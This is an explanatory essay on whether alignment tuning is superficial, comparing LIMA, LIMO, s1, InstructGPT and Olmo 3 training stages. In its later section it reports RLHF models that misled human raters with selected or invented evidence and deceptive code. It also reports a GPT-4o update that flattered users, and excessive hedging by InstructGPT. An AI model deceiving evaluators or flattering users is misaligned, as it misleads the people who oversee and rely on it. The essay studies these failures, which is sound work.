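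The researchers conclude that language models are not limited to the knowledge they learn in pretraining. That is true, but it is weaker evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis than it sounds, because anyone can add a fact to a prompt. The gain in reasoning is more interesting, though a defender of the hypothesis could reply that the base model already knew how to combine two facts and that tuning made it do so more reliably. Training also made hallucinations about the events less common but did not eliminate them.

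### Measuring a capability in bits

A count of examples is a crude measure of how much tuning adds. A thousand one-line answers contain much less information than a thousand long articles, and a prompt or a small change to the parameters involves no training examples. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a program-length measure that puts all of these on one scale.

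For a task T and a target score δ, they define

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model with parameters θ

The first quantity is the task's complexity. A program that solves word problems from scratch has to handle English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. The second quantity can be much smaller because the program can use the model for both. The difference between the two is how much information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks that are complex without a pretrained model become simple with one.

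Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program, so the team built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some contained a prompt, others contained training examples and code to tune the model on them, and the longest contained an adapter, a set of extra parameters that changes the model's behavior. Standard Python libraries did not count toward the length.

The programs used the model's own predictions to compress the text they stored. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Apart from the base of the logarithm, this is the same as a term in the SFT loss. Text to which the model already gives high probability therefore takes few bits to store.

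LIMA's training set is small but not tiny by this measure. Its thousand answers contain about 685,000 tokens. If the base model gave each token a probability of around 1/8, encoding the answers would take about 2 million bits, or 260 kilobytes.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues found much shorter programs that worked well. Without adaptation, their three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. For English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

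Higher scores required much longer programs. Raising Olmo3-32B from 72.2% to 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, about 275 times as long as the one that reached 72.2%, and the team's largest programs scored little higher. SmolLM3, the smallest model, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes), while Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits on the same test. SmolLM3's 3 billion parameters take up about 6 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so its program was probably a complete new set of parameters.

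Programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either model after its developers' full post-training. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than shorten the program needed to reach the old best score.

These results come with several caveats, most of which the researchers state themselves:

- All the lengths are upper limits. A shorter program might exist that nobody has found, so a large figure does not prove that a task needs that much information.
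- The team could not estimate a task's complexity without a model, and so could not measure how much information a model contains about it.
- The developers had included training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test in post-training, which could partly explain why such short programs were enough afterwards. The team ran two further tasks to separate out this effect.
- The length covers only the finished program. Someone who tries hundreds of prompts or training sets to find a good short one also uses computing power and labeled data, and none of that counts.

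The last point matters to a developer, who has to pay for the search. A 545-byte program can be expensive to find.

### A good score or the best score

In both studies, a little tuning produces a large gain, but reaching higher scores takes much more information. They differ over what it means for a capability to be present after pretraining.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues say a model already has a capability if a short program is enough to get a good score from it. By that definition, the 545-byte program is strong evidence for the hypothesis. They say Raghavendra and colleagues assume instead that a model that already has a capability should need only a few examples to reach its best score. Under that assumption, the rising curves refute the hypothesis. The same data can therefore support either side. For example, under the power law, Llama-3-8B gets 57% of its 7,000-example score from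 the first 100 examples and needs the other 6,900 for the rest.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues made the target score part of their definition for this reason, and they decline to say which combination of length and score counts as superficial. This makes the disagreement clearer but the hypothesis harder to refute. If the hypothesis is only that a pretrained model makes many tasks much simpler, hardly anyone would deny it. Zhou and colleagues made the bolder claim that alignment mostly teaches format. Reasoning errors kept falling after format errors had leveled off, which is evidence against that claim.

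A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, disputes the corollary instead, arguing that the hypothesis is false if a small set of examples isn't sufficient. As with Nardo's critique, whether the argument holds depends on what "sufficient" means. A thousand examples weren't sufficient for the best GSM8K score in any of the power-law fits above, but they may well be sufficient for a chatbot that people enjoy using.

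Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose a different criterion, based on what a model can produce within a realistic number of attempts. They call this set of behaviors the model's accessible support. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviors already in the set more likely, and creates one if it enlarges the set. The limit on attempts is needed because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so without a limit almost every correct solution would already be in the set.

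Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts. In 100 attempts, it has a 63% chance of at least one correct solution (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If tuning raises the success rate to 50%, the benchmark score rises by 49 points, but this counts as elicitation because the model could already reach the solution. A rising accuracy curve alone therefore cannot show that training created a new capability. A researcher would also have to give the base model many attempts at the problems that only the tuned model solves. The result will depend on how many attempts seem realistic, so this criterion has an arbitrary threshold too.

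### Competition mathematics from a thousand examples

In early 2025, two teams reported that about a thousand examples could teach a model to solve competition mathematics. Both tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct model on difficult problems with long worked solutions. They tested the tuned models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American high-school competition, and on MATH500, a set of 500 generally easier competition problems.

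In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned a model on 817 examples. Its accuracy on two math tests rose, from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500. When the same model was tuned instead on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, a large public collection, it scored 6.5% on AIME and 59.2% on MATH500, well below its scores before tuning. Tuning it on 114,000 examples from another set, OpenThoughts, gave 50.2% and 80.6%.

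The abstract of *LIMO* reports a 40.5-point improvement across ten benchmarks over models trained on 100 times more data. That figure compares LIMO with the NuminaMath model, which performed worse after its extra training. LIMO's average was still well above those of the OpenThoughts model (by 14.5 points) and the untuned model (by 22.9 points).

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,000 examples and compared it with several others of the same size. In the table, "teacher" means the model that wrote the training solutions.

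| Model | Reasoning examples | Teacher | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Untuned | None | 26.7% | 84.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 50.0% | 92.6% |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 43.3% | 82.4% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3% | 93.0% |
| R1-distill | 800,000 | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% |

On MATH500, s1 is within two points of a model tuned on 800 times as many examples, but on the harder AIME problems it is more than 22 points behind. The gap between a good score and the best one appears again here, and its size depends on the difficulty of the test. The rows differ in teacher as well as number of examples, and Sky-T1 did worse than s1 despite having 17 times as much data. Muennighoff and colleagues call it an open question whether training on 1,000 examples could match R1-distill.

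"s1: Simple test-time scaling" also reports a cleaner comparison, in which the same model was tuned on all 59,000 problems from which the thousand were picked. That model scored 53.3% on AIME, against 50.0% for s1 under the same settings, and the paper concludes that the full set offers no substantial gain. But with only 30 problems, the 95% interval for the full set's advantage runs from −13 to +20 points, so the full set could be much better on hard problems without this test detecting it. On MATH500 the interval is −2.6 to +2.2 points, so there the thousand examples did come close to matching the full set. Training on them took 7 GPU-hours, against 394 for the full set.

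AIME scores are noisy. The untuned model, for example, scored 16.5% in one paper and 26.7% in the other. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues usually took a single answer, so one more correct answer raised their score by 3.3 points.

### When a change of style changes the answer

An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the solutions in s1's training examples. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rejected ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning, and it still learned to solve harder problems. It probably learned to write out long attempts and check them, since it can't have learned much mathematics from solutions that were wrong almost half the time.

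The models tuned on LIMO's data also used more words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe". In the study of word choice by Lin and colleagues, such words would count as style, but in a long solution they can affect the result, because a model that has just written "Wait" is likely to look for a mistake. Muennighoff and colleagues used this in a technique called budget forcing. When the model produces the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces it with "Wait". In their example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then continues after the added word and finds three.

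Budget forcing raised s1's AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%. That is two more problems out of 30, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result makes it hard to separate format from capability. If a habit of checking counts as format, then changing the format can make a model more accurate, and the hypothesis becomes easier to defend but less informative.

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the ability to reason was already in the model after pretraining and that their examples activated it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) puts this more strongly, describing the result as "revealing that reasoning capability is latent in pretrained weights". Muennighoff and colleagues also tested repeated sampling. They gave the untuned model up to 64 attempts at each problem and took its most common answer, but it still could not catch up with s1. This doesn't settle the question,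 because by Li and Liu's criterion one would need to know whether the right answer appeared in any of the attempts, even if it was never the most common.

### What the example count leaves out

LIMO and s1 added their 817 and 1,000 examples to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developer had already post-trained. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that post-training greatly shortens the program needed for a good score. The LIMO and s1 results therefore don't show what a thousand examples would do for a model fresh from pretraining.

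Earlier training mattered a great deal. When Ye and colleagues tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design, on the same 817 examples, it scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. They attribute the difference to the newer model's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. This is probably the main reason, though the two models' post-training also differed. To show the scale of such data, they cite Llama 3, whose developers used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, which by their figures is about twice the size of Llama 2's entire pretraining text.

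Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly how much of this material Qwen2.5 had seen, or whether it included the AIME 2024 problems, which were public before the model's release. The 2025 competition is a better check because it took place after the release. GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), the project's code repository, reports that LIMO scored 44.6% on it. That is lower than the 57.1% for 2024, but far too high for memorized answers to explain most of LIMO's success.

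The number of examples also leaves out the work of stronger models. The LIMO team started with tens of millions of problems and used several models, including DeepSeek-R1, to find the ones that were hard even for those models. Some of the same models then wrote many of the candidate solutions. Gemini wrote all of s1's solutions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes s1's successor, s1.1, which uses solutions from DeepSeek-R1 instead. DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, so LIMO and s1.1, like Alpaca, benefit from another company's reinforcement learning. More generally, Li and Liu say that fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers can teach a weaker model behavior it would not have produced by itself.

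Whether LIMO's careful selection was necessary is less clear. The team's own experiments suggest that it helped. Training on the best-organized and most thoroughly checked solutions to 500 problems gave an AIME score about 15 points higher than training on the worst. But *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) tuned Qwen2.5-32B separately on LIMO's data and on a second set that it labels low quality, and the second set gave a higher average over four benchmarks, 68.8% compared with 61.6%. The second set also stayed ahead in all four test settings. On AIME 2025 it scored 50% and LIMO's data scored 40%, a difference of three problems. In July 2025 GAIR-NLP released a second version of LIMO with a new dataset, a new model and a revised paper.

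## Comparing supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on the same base model

Accuracy keeps rising as developers add examples, but they could put that effort into reinforcement learning instead. Finding out which works better requires comparing the two on the same base model, which LIMA's comparisons with commercial chatbots did not do. The most useful evidence comes from projects that tested their models after each stage of training.

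### InstructGPT against its supervised version

OpenAI's InstructGPT project included such a comparison in 2022. Ouyang and colleagues tuned one copy of the largest GPT-3 on labelers' demonstrations alone and put another through the full RLHF procedure. On prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to training, labelers preferred the RLHF model in 73.4% of comparisons, give or take 2 points. On the rating scale that leaderboards use, that is a lead of about 176 points, more than the 143 by which GPT-4 led LIMA with ties split equally. (This conversion and the other calculations below are new arithmetic on published figures unless a source is named.)

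The two models shared a base model but did not train on the same kinds of prompt:

| Training step | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | What labelers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The test prompts came from customers. Supervised tuning used only 1,430 customer prompts, while RLHF added more than 50,000. Some of the RLHF model's lead may therefore come from training on more customer prompts, and more demonstrations for such prompts might have narrowed it.

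The demonstrations were also very short, averaging about 43 tokens compared with about 685 for LIMA's answers. OpenAI's 13,000 examples therefore contained slightly less answer text than LIMA's thousand. A model that learns to write 43-token answers is at a disadvantage with raters who like detail. In a separate test of toxicity, raters liked the supervised model's answers least, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that these answers may have been very short or degenerate. The 73.4% is good evidence that RLHF beat this supervised model, but better demonstrations could have narrowed the gap.

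The same study also found that tuning on examples resembling customers' requests worked far better than tuning on many more examples that did not, which supports Zhou and colleagues. OpenAI tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Those models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of comparisons with the one tuned on 13,000 demonstrations.

Most of the study's results on accuracy compare InstructGPT with the untuned GPT-3. For example, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers on tasks such as summarization, compared with 41% for GPT-3. That difference includes the effect of the demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much RLHF added.

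### Scores after each stage of a modern recipe

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its models' training data, code, and scores at each training stage. Its 2025 paper, *Olmo 3*, describes two kinds of model built on the same base. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both go through SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

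The preference tuning uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a better answer y₊ and a worse answer y₋, it minimizes

loss = − log σ( β · log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β · log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, π is the model in training and π₀ is the model at the start of this stage. The loss falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one. In the reinforcement learning stage, programs check answers to mathematics, code and instruction-following prompts, and a language model scores general chat. Language models, not people, provide the preference signals, so the recipe differs from RLHF in the original sense.

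These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter models, as percentages:

| Test | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: + DPO | Instruct: + RL | Think: SFT | Think: + DPO | Think: + RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 68.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
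| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 | 33.1 | 37.0 | 30.9 |

The first column for each model includes what the base model could already do, so the table shows what the later stages added to SFT but not what SFT added to the base model. The later stages improved the Instruct model a great deal. DPO produced most of the improvement in code and all of the improvement in chat, while reinforcement learning produced about 35 of the 50 points gained on AIME.

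Reinforcement learning lowered both models' scores by almost 10 points on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares open-ended answers. This returned the Think model to its score after SFT, even though its IFBench score had risen by 31 points and its AIME score by 12. A developer who relied on AlpacaEval alone would have concluded that two stages of training had achieved nothing. Gudibande and colleagues found the reverse problem, that preferences can rise without accuracy.

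Scores for recalling facts changed little overall and fell after reinforcement learning. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that knowledge comes from pretraining.

Better supervised data can provide some of the gains of reinforcement learning. On AIME, the Think model scored higher after SFT alone (66.2%) than the Instruct model did after all three training stages (57.9%). However, the Think model's SFT used over 2 million examples, so this comparison does not test small-data tuning. Many of those examples also contained reasoning written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which were themselves trained with reinforcement learning.

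The developers also tried different combinations of the stages on the 7-billion-parameter Think model. Its average over ten tests was 70.1% after SFT, 71.9% with reinforcement learning added, 72.7% with DPO added, and 74.1% with both. Each figure comes from a single run, so the order of the middle two could be due to chance. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) also reports consistent gains from the reinforcement learning stage at two model sizes in the previous generation of Olmo models.

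### What imitation leaves out

SFT can be seen as a restricted form of reinforcement learning. Jiang and colleagues explain that its updates are the same as those of a reinforcement learner with this reward:

reward = 1 / π(y | x) if y is exactly the example answer, and 0 otherwise

SFT gives no reward for an equally good answer that is worded differently from the training example. The reward is also largest for the examples the model is least likely to produce, so SFT pushes the model hardest toward answers furthest from what it would have written.

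Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward any good answer the model produces. Olmo's version builds on a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a prompt, a checker scores them, and each answer receives

advantage = its reward − the average reward of the group

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes answers like the two correct ones more likely and answers like the six wrong ones less likely. The wrong answers are useful because they are mistakes this model actually makes. Someone has to supply the correct final answer, but not a written solution.

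Reinforcement learning helps most where good answers are easier to recognize than to write. Tests can check a program even if nobody could find a person to write it for a training set, and a reward model can rank essays that are better than any the labelers could write. The drawback is that the model has to generate all those answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, generation took about 14 times as much computing as the updates, and the original run lasted about 15 days.

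Jiang and colleagues describe work in which penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding correct ones, often matched or beat standard reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* includes an easier-to-interpret experiment on how much bad answers contribute. The developers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. They gave one copy more SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model. They trained another copy with DPO on the same answers, each paired with a worse one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B.

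| Model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 70.3% | 58.8% | 67.0% | 79.7% |
| More SFT on the good answers | 64.5% | 52.8% | 55.1% | 76.0% |
| DPO on good and bad answers | 72.9% | 66.3% | 72.6% | 75.2% |

Imitating the good answers made the model worse on all ten tests. The developers think this happened because these answers were weaker than the data the model had already trained on. But the model still learned from the difference between good and bad answers, at least in mathematics and code.

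This is strong evidence that negative examples can help once imitation has stopped working. It is less relevant to a model like LIMA, which has seen only a thousand examples and probably still has a lot to gain from more SFT. The experiment also doesn't test whether a model benefits from learning from its own answers, since other models wrote both answers in every pair.

### New rules and narrower answers

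If reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems and SFT mainly teaches it to copy solutions, the difference should show up on unfamiliar problems. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one task, a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards arithmetically to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

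Under the new rule, reinforcement learning raised the text version's accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further SFT lowered it to 3.4%. The researchers saw the same pattern in a navigation task where the directions changed. Still, the paper's title overstates the result a little. Accuracy reached only 15% after reinforcement learning, and the model needed some SFT first because its answers were otherwise too disorganized for reinforcement learning to work. Each task also had a single rule that a model could overlearn, whereas a varied training set like LIMA's gives a model less opportunity to memorize one pattern.

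In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran a comparison closer to ordinary chatbot use. They trained models from the same base with supervised fine-tuning and with RLHF, on summarization and instruction following. The RLHF models did better on unfamiliar inputs, and their advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data. But language models did much of the judging, so the result has some of the same weaknesses as a preference vote.

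The tradeoff was that the RLHF models gave much less varied answers than the SFT models when given the same prompt several times. This is often harmless, since a user with a tax question doesn't want a different answer each time. But it matters to someone who wants ten story ideas, and it can't be measured by a test that uses only one answer per prompt.

In *Olmo 3*, DPO made the model's word choices more predictable, but the model solved more competition problems when given many attempts, so less randomness doesn't always mean fewer solutions.

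### Form from eight examples

In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) separate the contributions of SFT and reinforcement learning unusually clearly. They started with a base model of 1 billion parameters and the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. They damaged the worked solutions used for SFT, for instance by swapping a division for a multiplication and carrying the error through to the end. They made 361 versions of the training set, varying the type of error, its position and the share of damaged solutions. Then they trained a model on each version and gave every model the same reinforcement learning on the undamaged problems.

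A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was correct. With supervised fine-tuning alone, accuracy fell from 43.61% on clean data to an average of 13.80% when every solution was damaged. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy was close to 60% at every level of damage, within half a percentage point of the result for clean data.

Next they replaced the worked solutions with three-line examples that showed only the layout of an answer. Each example contained one sum, and in some sets every sum was wrong (for example, 655 + 115 = 26).

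| Training before the test | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT on correct worked solutions | 43.61% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 35.00% |
| SFT on correct worked solutions, then reinforcement learning | 60.71% |
| SFT on eight correct sums, then reinforcement learning | 60.93% |
| SFT on eight wrong sums, then reinforcement learning | 69.30% |

Eight false sums can't have taught the model arithmetic, so they must have taught it how to lay out an answer. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of an answer from SFT and discovers the reasoning during reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues made a similar claim about form, but they used 1,000 examples instead of 8. The conclusion about reasoning suggests that a small set of examples works better as preparation for reinforcement learning than as a substitute for it.

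The exact scores need some caution because training runs probably vary a good deal by chance. A model that started with eight wrong sums scored more than 8 points higher than one that started with eight correct sums, and it is hard to see why wrong sums would be better preparation. With 1,319 test questions, that gap is too large to come from the choice of questions. Still, nearly all the models that started with layout examples beat all 361 that started with worked solutions, so the overall pattern looks solid for this model and test.

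Because GSM8K uses a single layout, it is also a poor guide to how many examples a general chatbot needs. The reinforcement learning used 7,473 problems with known answers, so it was not small either.

### Does reinforcement learning find anything new?

To tell whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities or only elicits them, researchers measure pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

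pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. Take a test with two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 5%. Afterward it solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 47% | 98% |
| After reinforcement learning | 47.5% | 50% | 50% |

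With one attempt per problem, the trained model looks far better. With 64, the original model is ahead because it eventually solves B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in real models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained versions did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them when given many. The researchers concluded that this training mostly makes the base model's existing solutions more frequent and can leave the trained model unable to find others.

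One reason to expect this is that a model trained with GRPO can only learn from problems it sometimes solves. If it fails a problem in all eight attempts, the average reward is zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model, which RLHF uses, has a similar effect. Li and Liu show that the best possible result of training with that penalty is

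new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp( reward / β )

Suppose the correct answer starts at a probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, while wrong answers earn nothing. Its probability rises to about 7% with β at 0.5, and to 99.6% with β at 0.1. A large improvement can therefore come entirely from giving more weight to an answer the model already had, but an answer that starts at zero probability stays there whatever the reward.

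But these arguments do not prove that reinforcement learning can never find anything new. A model that improves on easy problems may occasionally begin to solve harder ones, and then it can learn from those too. Many recent recipes, including Olmo 3's, also drop the penalty, which lets the model move further from where it began.

Later work has also challenged the measurements, because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of including the correct one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a solution only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, and by that standard the trained models kept their lead as attempts increased. Luck doesn't explain all of the original result, since Yue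 and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning.

The length of training may matter more. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. They report that it solved some problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. The developers of Olmo 3.1 Think extended its predecessor's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300, and the model was still improving when they ran out of computing power. This shows that early results can understate the gains, but it doesn't show that the later gains were new capabilities.

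*Olmo 3* also reports that DPO improved the Think model's results on AIME at every number of attempts tested, up to 32, and describes this as expanding what the model can solve. This is encouraging for preference tuning, but 32 attempts is a modest number in this debate, and a crossover could still appear with more attempts.

Yue and colleagues found that SFT on a stronger model's solutions could extend the range of problems a base model can solve. This is the opposite of the usual view that SFT brings out existing abilities and reinforcement learning creates new ones. For the same reason, Li and Liu argue that knowing which method was used isn't enough to tell whether training creates abilities or brings out existing ones, and that one has to ask where the candidate answers came from.

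Short runs of reinforcement learning seem mainly to make existing abilities reliable, though longer runs may sometimes do more. Reliability is already a large benefit for someone choosing a chatbot, because a user who asks a question once gets little from a model that would have answered correctly on the fiftieth attempt, unless something can pick out the correct answer from many attempts.

### Training on the yardstick

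In mathematics, a program can check whether training has improved a model. RLHF has no such check, so a higher win rate may mean that the answers are better or that they better suit the raters' habits.

InstructGPT hedged too much, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly because OpenAI had told its labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. When they asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The reward model correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers whose data it had not been trained on, close to the 73% rate at which labelers agreed with each other. Even so, reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers with high scores, so it will tend to find answers that the reward model scores too highly.

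Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how RLHF can affect raters' judgment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They compared models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems. The researchers could check the models' responses against known answers, but the raters couldn't see those answers and had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether a response was correct.

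After RLHF, the models convinced the raters more often but were no better at the tasks. The rate at which raters accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. On the reading questions, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. On the programming problems, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests raters tended to try.

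This same-base comparison shows that RLHF can widen the gap between what raters prefer and what is accurate, but not that it always does. The tasks were hard to check in the time allowed, and raters with better tools or more time would have been harder to mislead.

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, that made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

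The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in small trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI, which had no specific test for sycophancy, gave more weight to the positive figures and released it. Because the training rewarded what users liked and the trial measured the same thing, the trial was unlikely to reveal that the training had gone wrong. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up reward, but it shows how a model can win a preference test and still be worse for its users.

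When Olmo's developers ran reinforcement learning only on instruction-following prompts graded by automatic checkers, higher scores for following the instructions came with lower chat scores. Mixing in other tasks, including chat answers graded by a language model, largely prevented this trade-off.

### Advantages that don't depend on votes

Reinforcement learning has a clear advantage over SFT in mathematics, code and instructions that a program can check. Olmo's scores support this directly and don't depend on raters' preferences. The size of the advantage depends on the supervised data, since training on long solutions from a strong teacher can produce much of the same gain before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning also seems to improve performance on unfamiliar problems, but the evidence comes from a few narrow tasks and from language-model judges.

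These advantages belong mostly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The case for RLHF, the method LIMA was supposed to match, is weaker without human preference votes. InstructGPT beat its supervised version most clearly in human preference comparisons, and Wen and colleagues found cases where RLHF made answers more persuasive but not more correct. RLHF is still useful for conversation and advice, which verifiable rewards can't cover.

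None of these studies settles the original question, because none tunes one copy of a modern base model on about 1,000 examples and another with full RLHF, then tests both for preference and accuracy. The closest is probably the comparison of URIAL with Meta's RLHF version of Llama-2-70B, but URIAL prompts the base model instead of tuning it, the base model is older, and a language model judged the responses.

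Olmo 3 would suit the missing experiment because anyone can download the base model and the versions from each later stage. A team could tune the base model on LIMA's examples in a few hours and run the same tests on the result. To test RLHF in the original sense, the team would also have to collect human comparisons, because Olmo 3's comparisons come from language models.

Even then, a modern base model starts with more relevant training than LLaMA did in 2023. Late in pretraining, Olmo's developers add instructions, answers and worked reasoning to the text. In one experiment, including this material raised the base model's average mathematics score from 43.1% to 48.7% before any post-training. If a thousand examples turned such a model into a good assistant, the many examples it had already seen would be partly responsible.

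## Testing safety and reliability

A chatbot can win a preference test and still do harm in a small share of its answers, because the test counts all losses alike. An answer that loses because it threatens the user lowers the chatbot's score no more than one that loses because it is a little dull.

Nardo's imaginary chatbot, which abuses the user one time in ten, shows how this works. Suppose it beats its rival in 60% of comparisons when it behaves, with no ties, and loses every comparison in which it is abusive. Then

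win rate = 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 0% = 54%

It comes out ahead, and would stay ahead until it abused the user more than one time in six. Yet someone who sends it 20 messages has an 88% chance of being abused at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). (The calculations in this section are new arithmetic unless a source is named.)

Anyone who read the answers would notice a 10% failure rate. If the rate were one in a thousand, a test with 300 prompts would have a 74% chance of producing no abusive answers, but a service that answered a million messages a day would produce a thousand abusive answers daily.

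### LIMA's 30 sensitive prompts

Zhou and colleagues checked safety separately. The training set included 13 refusals, and 30 of the 300 test prompts were potentially sensitive. LIMA answered 24 of those 30 safely (80%), including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it did worse when the bad intent was only implied. For example, it gave practical advice to a user who wanted to drug a neighbor's barking dog.

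These samples are very small. For a proportion p measured on n prompts, the Wilson interval works better than the simpler formula used earlier for net preference:

95% interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This gives about 63% to 90% for 24 out of 30, and 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10. So LIMA might fail on malicious prompts like these anywhere from about one time in six to most of the time.

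Even a perfect score would have left the failure rate quite uncertain. If a chatbot fails with probability f, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. No failures in 30 trials is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%, and no failures in 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

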